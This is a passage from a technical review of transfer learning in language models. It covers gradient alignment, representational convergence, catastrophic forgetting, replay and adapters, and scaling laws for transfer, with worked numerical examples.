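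The prediction can fail if a shortcut works nearly as well as the true cause, as stored motifs seem to do for ESM-2. Different causes can also produce identical data. A sequence that repeats A, B, C forever could record traffic lights or the beats of a waltz, and a network could predict it perfectly without being able to tell which.

Even where the argument succeeds, it explains only why a model learns the latent structure behind its training data. The discs on an Othello board don't influence English text, so modelling them doesn't improve predictions of English. Learning about a cause in one domain can help in another only if that cause affects both. For example, a program and an English description of it depend on the same procedure, so a model that learned the procedure from one might predict the other better.

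### Reusing the same computation

Domains with different subjects can require the same operations. A model may need to copy a name from earlier in a story or a variable from earlier in a program, and it has to track nested brackets in code and nested clauses in English. If training on one domain builds parts that perform these operations, the model can use them in another, perhaps as components of more complex skills. This explanation predicts that particular parts will keep their function in the new domain, and that removing them will eliminate the benefit.

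The clearest evidence comes from small networks. Shinnick and colleagues trained two-layer networks to repeat their input, then to find the value paired with a marker in a list. Networks that kept all their weights from the first task averaged 18.8% on the second, while those that kept only their attention layers averaged 99.0%. The attention layers had apparently learned a form of copying that both tasks need. Attention layers also accounted for most of the benefit that training on cellular automata brought to modelling web text.

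Shinnick and colleagues also built a network from the attention layers of a model that had learned to remove duplicates and the MLP layers of one trained on a cellular automaton. After further training, it scored between 80% and 99% on tests of recall, sorting and two kinds of addition. Each of the original models, transferred whole, scored below 20% on recall. Different parts of a network can therefore hold different skills. But the researchers could not explain why training on nested brackets helped with recall and training on crossing brackets did not, so they can't yet use this explanation to predict reliably which training will help.

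Evidence from larger language models is weaker. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared each model's activations on ordinary inputs with its activations when the important words were masked. They used the differences to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer, then studied the 400 most important connections for each task.

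If copying is a general-purpose skill, the induction heads described earlier should matter for many tasks. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 24 of them induction heads. The published figures imply that 19 of those 24 were among the 109 heads that mattered for one set of questions, but 24 heads chosen at random would include about 18 of the 109. The overlap is therefore no better than chance, even though the answers are in the text and copying should help to find them. For one sentiment dataset, only 2 of the 24 were among the 80 heads that mattered, which is well below chance.

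Sharing components can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues examined 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks and found that fine-tuning on one task usually lowered performance on the other. The loss tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance, so the overlap probably contributed to the loss. This may be because the two tasks need the same component to do different things.

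Reusing an operation in another domain is more likely to help when fine-tuning strengthens the operation without changing what it does. Li and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning preserved and strengthened a model's existing entity-tracking mechanism instead of building a new one.

### Do training steps point the same way?

A gradient lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training on domain A moves the parameters a small distance against A's gradient, *g*_A. If the learning rate is η, the effect on domain B is

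change in loss on B ≈ −η (*g*_A · *g*_B)

The inner product *g*_A · *g*_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Suppose a network has two parameters, with gradients (1, 2) for A and (2, −0.5) for B. The inner product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1, so a step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.01. If B's gradient is (−2, 0.5) instead, the inner product is −1 and the same step raises the loss on B by about 0.01.

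The formula holds only for small steps because it treats the loss as a straight line, while real losses curve. In the first example, suppose that changing the two parameters by *a* and *b* changes the loss on B by 2*a* − 0.5*b* + *a*² + *b*². A step on A sets *a* = −η and *b* = −2η, so the actual change in the loss on B is −η + 5η².

| Learning rate | Predicted change in loss on B | Actual change |
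|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0095 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 |

Gradients change as training proceeds, so their alignment at the start may be a poor predictor of the result after thousands of steps. Common optimisers also rescale the step separately for each parameter, which can reverse the sign of the prediction.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Transferability for General Reasoning*, 2026) used gradient alignment to decide which subjects a model should practise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, logic, science, questions about tables, and simulation (working out a program's input or output without running it). Their method favoured subjects whose gradients aligned with those of other subjects and that the model could currently learn a lot from. Average accuracy was 33.9% for Qwen and 31.3%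 for Llama, compared with 31.8% and 29.2% with even sampling across subjects, and 32.1% and 28.5% with a method that considered only how much the model could learn. Alignment therefore seems to have some predictive value.

The cosine measures how well two gradients align. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. In the first example above it is 0.22. Nearly all the measured cosines were between −0.15 and 0.15. The gradients for tables aligned best with those for simulation and science. The gradients for mathematics and programming had slightly negative cosines with those for almost every other subject, and the most negative with each other.

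In separate experiments, training on tables alone raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics alone raised them by 5.0. The cosines suggest the same order, but mathematics still helped despite its generally poor alignment. Llama also scored 5.0 points higher on a mathematics test with the new method than with even sampling, although it trained on less mathematics. Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to general skills that the gradient measure does not capture. Qwen gained only 0.5 points on the same test, which is within the variation between runs.

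The formula also predicts equal benefits in both directions, because *g*_A · *g*_B equals *g*_B · *g*_A. Yet in the GRPO experiments in the previous section, science training helped with mathematics much more than mathematics training helped with science. This doesn't refute the formula, which describes the change in loss after one step, whereas the experiments measured accuracy after many steps. It does show that one-step alignment leaves out a lot. The formula also doesn't explain why two gradients align. One possible reason is shared computation, in which case alignment would be a way of detecting reuse rather than a competing explanation for transfer.

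### Do models converge on the same representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, apply the common-cause argument to different kinds of data. An image and its caption are two views of the same scene, so a vision model and a language model that both inferred the scene would represent it in similar ways. They propose that models represent data in more similar ways as they grow, and are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. If so, much of what a model learns from one kind of data should be useful for another.

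Part of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the researchers listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the share of the listed images whose captions are also listed, so three matches out of ten give 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Stronger language models scored higher.

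Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Measures that compare the overall layout of the data can give wider models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images and repeated the whole calculation many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

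calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall layout fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures differ both in what they compare and in how much of the layout they cover.

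Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 images, two models may match one car with another simply because there are few cars. With millions of images, a vision model might match a car with one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When the team enlarged the comparison set to 15 million, the vision-language score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

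The score for images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set. Since ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024, Koepke and colleagues think the agreement found by Gröger and colleagues also reflects broad categories.

Captions leave out much of what an image shows, so some disagreement between vision and language models is inevitable. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer captions for photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Agreement improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. They also compared 55 language models with the original vision model. Among recent language models, similarity to the vision model levelled off, whereas under the 2024 trend it should have kept rising with their reasoning and knowledge scores. The trend partly continued on two tests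 of common sense and text prediction. They did not test what happens when the vision and language models improve together.

Other critics question what the hypothesis means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't establish what a representation is about. For example, if part of a network responds to horses and also to cows in the dark, correlation alone can't show whether it represents horses and sometimes makes mistakes, or represents both. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data align, but objects that the endpoint Huh and colleagues describe is a probability distribution over events, not a representation.

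Even if separate models developed very similar internal representations, that would not show that training in one domain improves performance in another. Models can also work together without this similarity, since Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models behaved compatibly despite different internal representations. Agreement on broad categories might help a model apply what it learned from text to images, but it gives little reason to expect training on Python to improve reasoning in English.

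### Surprising successes and missing failures

These explanations are needed only if positive transfer is common. A sceptic could argue that it only looks common, because researchers try many combinations of training data and tests, and publish surprising successes more readily than null results. Suppose 40 teams each study a different pair of domains with no real transfer between them, and each has a 5% chance of finding a gain by luck. On average, two teams will find one, and if only those two publish, readers won't see the other 38 results.

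Selection within a single experiment has a similar effect, as Gröger and colleagues showed for reporting the best pair of layers. In psychology, correcting for publication bias helped eliminate the far-transfer effect in Gobet and Sala's analysis.

Selective publication can't easily explain results as large and repeatable as the finding that a model trained on Othello moves represents the board internally, and researchers have published null and negative results on code, artificial data and mathematics. The most doubtful findings are small gains on a few benchmarks, especially when they come from one training run.

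Pre-specified tests would help settle how common transfer is. Before training any models, researchers would publish their domains, tests, controls, number of runs and the smallest gain they would count as transfer, and commit to reporting every result. If they trained separately on each of ten domains and tested on the other nine, they could count how often transfer was positive, null or negative across 90 pairs.

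Researchers could also use gradient cosines or shared components to predict the result for each pair in advance. If they correctly predicted which pairs improved, that would support the explanation behind the predictions. If gains were rare and no more frequent than expected by chance, the sceptic would probably be right about many of the published successes.

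## When does specialised training fail to carry over, or do harm?

Specialised training often improves only the tasks it covers, and it can damage abilities the model already had. The damage tends to be worse when the model has little spare capacity or when training changes its outputs a lot. But even when a skill disappears from a model's answers, the network may still retain most of it.

Interference and forgetting do harm, unlike null transfer. Interference occurs when a model trains on two tasks together and does worse at one of them than if it had trained on that task alone. Forgetting occurs when training on a new task makes a model worse at one it had already learned. Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen described forgetting in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference, but most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

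An invented model with one adjustable number, *w*, can show how these outcomes are related. Its loss is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* − 3)² on task B, and *w* starts at 0.

| Training | Final *w* | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A, then B | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B together | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Training on A helps with B because it moves *w* in the direction that reduces the loss on B. Training on B afterwards makes the model worse at A, and training on both together produces a compromise value of *w* that is not the best for either task. If each task had its own adjustable number, both losses could reach 0, but training on A would not help with B.

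### Gains that stay with the trained task

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models to choose from lists of options. All their training data included intent classification, which means working out what a customer wants from a message, and some also included reasoning questions and long documents. The table shows the change in percentage points on four tests. Banking77 has 77 kinds of request from bank customers, MMLU covers academic subjects, TriviaQA covers general facts, and JevBench has 231 varied decisions.

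| Model and training data | Steps | Banking77 | MMLU | TriviaQA | JevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, intents only | 2,984 | +7.7 | −4.0 | +0.4 | −6.5 |
| 4B, intents and reasoning | 938 | +4.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| 4B, intents, reasoning and long documents | 375 | +6.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| 0.6B, intents only | 2,984 | +41.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.6B, intents and reasoning | 938 | +37.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
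| 0.6B, intents, reasoning and long documents | 375 | +38.3 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +1.3 |

Banking77 scores always rose, although the smaller model's large gain came partly from learning to answer in the required format. Scores on MMLU and TriviaQA mostly changed by about a point or less. Li and Wagle conclude that gains are limited to the kinds of task in the training data and that knowledge scores remain flat. However, the larger model lost 4.0 points on MMLU after training on intents alone. It also began to answer "yes" too often, which lowered its score on JevBench. But it trained for eight times as many steps as the model with the most varied data, so the narrow data may not be the only cause.

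Training can also do damage that benchmark scores don't show. Li and Wagle's training included a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. When they removed it, benchmark scores stayed about the same, but the larger model added stray text after its answer to 69 of the 231 JevBench questions, and the smaller one sometimes produced replies that never ended. Tests that only check which option a model prefers would miss both faults.

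The opposite mistake is to see damage where there is none. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 3-point loss in common-sense reasoning in all 12 fine-tuned versions of its models. The loss came from the way the test obtained the models' answers, although it looked like ordinary forgetting.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much specialised training changes a network by comparing medical models with the general models they came from. Given the same medical articles, both activated mostly the same units, and their weights were also very similar. However, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Subtracting the direction of the changes from a medical version of Llama 3 lowered its average score on medical tests from 72.4% to 25.3%, while the same operation on a medical version of Phi-3.5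 lowered the average by only half a point.

Tanwar and colleagues also report that combining the changes from several domains produced models that generalised better, so specialised changes don't have to conflict. But the combined models included changes from each domain, so this result doesn't show that medical training alone would help with another subject.

### Small models and limited capacity

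Interference is easiest to see in a model that is too small for its data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers trained a model of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave it a low loss in both languages.

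Capacity also limits what a model can learn later without forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two such models on Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

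Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, also attribute harm they found in small models to limited capacity. They fine-tuned five models on 10,000 mathematics problems from the OrcaMath collection and compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, a rank-8 adapter consists of two matrices, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The table below gives accuracy on OrcaMath.

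| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 6.0% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 11.5% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million | 25.0% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 7.0% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 18.5% | 24.2% | 22.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the two smallest models worse at the kind of problem they had practised. This is more a failure of training than of transfer, and the other three tests also covered only mathematics. Many of the scores were close to zero. For example, Nair and Tao say Qwen's score on SVAMP, a set of reworded arithmetic problems, collapsed from 2.3% to 0%. If the test had 300 problems, Qwen went from seven correct answers to none.

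The models' written answers are better evidence of damage. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model often repeated a step more than 20 times or made errors such as 15 + 7 = 30. Nair and Tao did not see the repetition in the original model or the LoRA version. In some passages they say ordinary fine-tuning is risky below 300 million parameters, and in others below 500 million. Five models are too few to locate the threshold.

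### Why sharing can both help and hurt

Tasks also compete in larger models. As the previous section described, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task damaged a dissimilar task more when the two shared more components, and that freezing those components reduced the damage.

In the invented model with one adjustable number, sharing that number between tasks can help or harm, depending on where it starts. When *w* starts at 0, training on A helps with B. If the model has already learned B, however, *w* starts at 3, and the same training moves it to 1, which raises the loss on B from 0 to 4. A shared component is most likely to help when both tasks still need it to change in the same direction. Pretraining has already adjusted a large model's components for many tasks, so changing them further for one task can easily make the model worse at others.

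This fits the finding that code can help during pretraining, when the model is still learning, while narrow fine-tuning often harms skills it already has. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose dissimilar tasks, such as translation and judging sentiment, so their results don't show that sharing is harmful between tasks that need the same operation. They also found that the layers that changed most during fine-tuning often didn't contain the most important components, so the total amount of change is a poor guide to which skills will get worse.

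### What predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model's outputs on the new task. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*_old(*y*) log [ *p*_old(*y*) / *p*_new(*y*) ]

Here *p*_old(*y*) and *p*_new(*y*) are the probabilities of an output *y* before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives two equally correct answers a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.02 if fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 if it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The model is always right in both cases, but the second change moves it much further from where it started and should cause more forgetting.

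Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Versions trained by reinforcement learning kept their scores on six unrelated tests almost unchanged. Versions trained by supervised fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task scored much lower on those tests than before, as in the mathematics experiments discussed earlier. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it tends to find solutions that the model was already fairly likely to produce, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards any solution in the examples.

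A smaller experiment tested this explanation more directly. The researchers trained a simple network to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, so each image had several correct answers. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A single curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the divergence than on the training method.

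In the language models, a similar curve explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship across its models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both papers, but the divergence does not fully explain forgetting.

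Developers also can't use it to predict which skill a model will lose. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on instructions made Qwen's answers cover 0.9% less of the requested information, Llama's 14.1% less and Gemma's 18.5% less. The models' ability to understand a passage they were given hardly changed.

### Learning rate, old data and adapters

Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduces forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Models fine-tuned at lower learning rates kept more of their English but needed proportionally more steps. Below a certain rate, lowering it further helped little.

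Mixing in old data, known as replay, can prevent most forgetting without slowing training down. In its simplest form, the model minimises

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

where λ sets how much the old data counts. Developers often don't have the original data, so Marek and colleagues had models generate their own. A model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding with only the last three digits kept. Without replay, each new task wiped out the earlier ones. When the model also trained on examples it had generated of the earlier tasks, it forgot none of them.

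The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had written itself almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. But when the researchers used another developer's pretraining data for replay and trained on it in the ordinary way, the model forgot more than it did without replay. They suggest that the unfamiliar text gave the model more new material to learn.

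*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a formula to the effect of old data:

*L*_after = *L*_before + *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*) × *N*)^α + *E*

*L*_before and *L*_after are the losses on pretraining data before and after fine-tuning, *D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens, *N* is the model size, and *p* is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting grows with *D* and shrinks as *N* or *p* increases. If *B* were 100, for example, a mixture with 1% pretraining data would make 1 + *Bp* equal to 2, which would reduce forgetting as much as doubling the model's size. Adding pretraining data barely affected how well the models learned the new domain.

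*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier and more pessimistic analysis, found that forgetting rises linearly as the loss on the new data falls. Developers could not avoid this by stopping early or training fewer parameters. That result covers conventional fine-tuning, so it doesn't conflict with the benefits of replay.

Marek and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on using adapters as protection. When they trained a model with 205 million parameters, it learned less mathematics with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more of the pretraining data. LoRA did help Nair and Tao's smallest models, but the two teams used very different learning rates for it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Wagle's larger model, when answering without reasoning first, scored best on JevBench after training that combined LoRA with the penalty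 on changed outputs. Without the penalty, LoRA still left the models with formatting faults.

A separate adapter for each domain protects earlier training better, because training one adapter can't overwrite another. In *CRMA*, Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B on five domains in turn. The loss on earlier domains rose by an average of 43% with a single shared adapter, but hardly changed with separate ones. These figures come from a company, ModelBrew AI, which withheld details of its own method that others would need to repeat the work. When the company used that method on Gemma-2-9B, the model still lost 10.2 points in school mathematics and 6.5 on MMLU. As in the invented model, training on one domain also can't help with another if the two share no trainable parameters.

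### Does a lost skill disappear?

Nayudu and colleagues cite a case in which training on a series of other tasks reduced Llama-2 13B's score in school mathematics from 28.8% to 2%. The model may still contain most of what it needs to solve the problems, so the drop alone doesn't prove that it has become narrow. Retraining the model on mathematics is one way to check, because a skill that has only become inaccessible should return much faster than a model without the skill could learn it.

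Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed what happens inside the network. They trained small models on an artificial language with four levels of grammar. At each level, several interchangeable rules could expand the same symbol, much as several phrases can express one idea. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the rules. The other half soon fell from about 50% of the rules in the models' output to almost none.

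When a deleted rule appeared in the input, however, the models still treated it as equivalent to the rules they continued to use, and predicted the continuation almost as well as possible. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it too began to fade. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model pretrained on two human languages and fine-tuned on one.

The learning rate affects the two stages differently. The time until a model stops using a rule is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it loses its internal representation of the rule is inversely proportional to the square of that rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the first stage takes 10 times as many steps and the second takes 100 times as many. A low rate therefore leaves more of the old skill intact when the model's behaviour changes. Pulling the weights towards their original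 values delayed or prevented the second stage.

A model can recover forgotten facts while training only on new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on new biographies that overlapped only with B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

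They explain the collapse with a simpler network in which each fact's representation has a part shared with other facts and an individual part. All the new answers come from the same half of the vocabulary, so early training pushes every representation, including those of the old facts, towards that half. The network then rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual one. If the individual part has length 1 and the shared part grows from 0 to 3, rescaling shrinks the individual part from 1 to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The network still stores the old facts but can't read them properly.

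Once the network has learned the new facts, a large shared part makes them harder to tell apart, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the later decline. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight changes that acted along the shared direction, the simple network recovered nearly all of set A. Removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

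Evidence from retraining and prompting also supports this. Palit and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who undid the forgetting with brief training on a few old examples, and Kotha and colleagues (2024), who restored lost abilities just by changing the prompt. A model that recovers this easily behaves more narrowly but still contains the skills it seemed to have lost. The later stages of both experiments suggest that longer training can remove the skill itself. To measure how much is left, researchers could retrain the model alongside a similar one that never had the skill and compare how many examples each needs to reach the same score. If they needed about the same number, little of the original skill would remain.

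## Does transfer grow with model size?

Larger pretrained models usually need less data to learn a new domain, at least when that data is scarce. There is less evidence that they gain more in domains for which they get no training data, and very little evidence that transfer reaches more domains as models grow. Results in earlier sections were also mixed. ESM-2's contact predictions improved little beyond 650 million parameters, while training on cellular automata still helped a language model with 3 billion parameters.

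### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most of these formulas are power laws. A simple one for model size is

loss = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−α)

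where *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *A* and α are constants. Suppose *E* is 1.7, α is 0.3 and a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.5. The avoidable part of its loss is 0.8. Ten times as many parameters multiply that part by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5, so the loss falls to 2.1 with 1 billion parameters and 1.9 with 10 billion.

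This formula describes performance, not transfer. Measuring transfer requires a matched control, which here is a model of the same size with no pretraining.

### From English to Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained some models on Python from random weights and pretrained others on 24 billion characters of English text before fine-tuning them on Python. A third group began with an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. The models and the Python datasets each varied in size by a factor of about 10,000.

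The researchers measured the benefit of pretraining as effective data transferred, or *D*_T. This is the amount of Python that a model of the same size would need to match the pretrained one if it started from random weights, minus the *D*_F characters used for fine-tuning. For example, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, did as well as one trained from random weights on roughly 300 million, so nearly all of the pretrained model's effective data came from pretraining.

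When Python was scarce, the results fitted a power law:

*D*_T = *k* × *D*_F^α × *N*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The constant *k* scales *D*_T, α describes how *D*_T changes with the amount of Python, and β describes how it changes with model size.

| Pretraining data | *k* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
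| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raises *D*_T by a factor of about 2.4 (10^0.38), and increasing it a hundredfold raises *D*_T by a factor of about 5.8. Ten times as much Python raises *D*_T by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining adds proportionally less as the fine-tuning data grows. For the model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a *D*_T of about 142 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. With 3 million characters of Python, the ratio falls to about 72. The estimate of 142 million is only half the value that Hernandez and colleagues read from their curves, so the formula can be well off for an individual model.

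Adding code in other languages to the pretraining data raised the estimate for the same model from 142 million to 545 million characters, but β was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining data. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends on the model's design and the target domain, not on the pretraining data. If they are right, better-matched pretraining data increases transfer at every model size without making it grow faster with size. They tested only two kinds of pretraining data and one target, which is not enough to establish this.

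The English text may have contained some Python. Without fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of their text. To check whether this came from Python already in the text, the researchers added that much Python to the pretraining data. If it had, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer from text.

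### When pretraining gets in the way

The power law fits well only when the target data is limited. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size would need to come within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python, and counted anything up to 10% of that amount as low data. In this range, models trained from random weights soon stopped improving as they got larger, because they had too little Python to learn from, while pretrained models kept improving.

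Pretraining could even hurt performance when Python was plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about 1 million parameters did better when trained from random weights than when pretrained first. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the weights less able to adapt. However, they hardly adjusted the fine-tuning settings, and acknowledge that better settings might have solved the problem and that large models might behave differently.

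A study of human languages also found that the advantage of pretraining can run out. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language at a time, starting either from random weights or from a model pretrained on many languages. The pretrained models did better at first, but the models that started from random weights overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

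Larger models kept the advantage for longer. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach the crossover grows as *N*^1.65, where *N* is the number of parameters. The paper gives two different constants for this formula, but the same exponent. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the number of tokens grows as *N*^0.65, and a model ten times as large would keep its advantage for about 4.5 times as many tokens. The pretrained model had already seen some of each target language, so part of its lead came from that earlier training, not from transfer between languages.

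### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues varied the model's size and the amount of fine-tuning data. Another group of scaling laws asks what would happen if the pretraining data grew without limit. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained image networks on computer-generated scenes and fine-tuned them on small sets of real photographs. For a fixed number of photographs, the results fitted

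test error = *A* × *n*^(−α) + *C*

where *n* is the number of generated images and *C* is the transfer gap, the error that remains however many of them the network sees. (The constants α and β have new values in each law.) Suppose *A* is 20, α is 0.5 and *C* is 0.3. The error is 0.50 with 10,000 generated images and 0.32 with a million, but it can never fall below 0.30. Beyond that point, a developer would need more realistic images or more photographs.

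More target data also reduces the gap. The full law proposed by Mikami and colleagues multiplies the whole error by *s*^(−β), where *s* is the number of real photographs. Pretraining on poorly matched data therefore need not limit a network permanently if fine-tuning can change all of its weights. According to Sengupta and colleagues, larger networks in these experiments consistently had smaller transfer gaps. This is direct evidence that size helps, but only for transfer from artificial images to real ones, which are fairly close domains.

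Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied nearly the same law to a language model:

loss = (*A* × *p*^(−α) + *G*) × *f*^(−β) + *E*

Here *p* is the number of pretraining steps, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *G* is the transfer gap and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *p* and *f* became. As *p* grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the loss approaches *G* × *f*^(−β) + *E*.

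He took a 2.8-billion-parameter model at 15 points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on small samples from five collections. The last column of the table shows the avoidable loss that would remain after unlimited pretraining, calculated from his fitted law at *f* = 1,000, near the top of the range he tested.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap *G* | Unavoidable loss *E* | Remaining avoidable loss |
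|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 1.758 | 0.11 |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.367 | 0.55 |
| Encyclopedia of a fictional world | 2.570 | 0.538 | 1.10 |

The gap for the encyclopedia was about 15 times the gap for mathematics papers. This is unsurprising, because general text does little to prepare a model for biographies of invented people. By the end of pretraining, at 143,000 steps, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.570, so more pretraining on the same kind of text would have made almost no difference.

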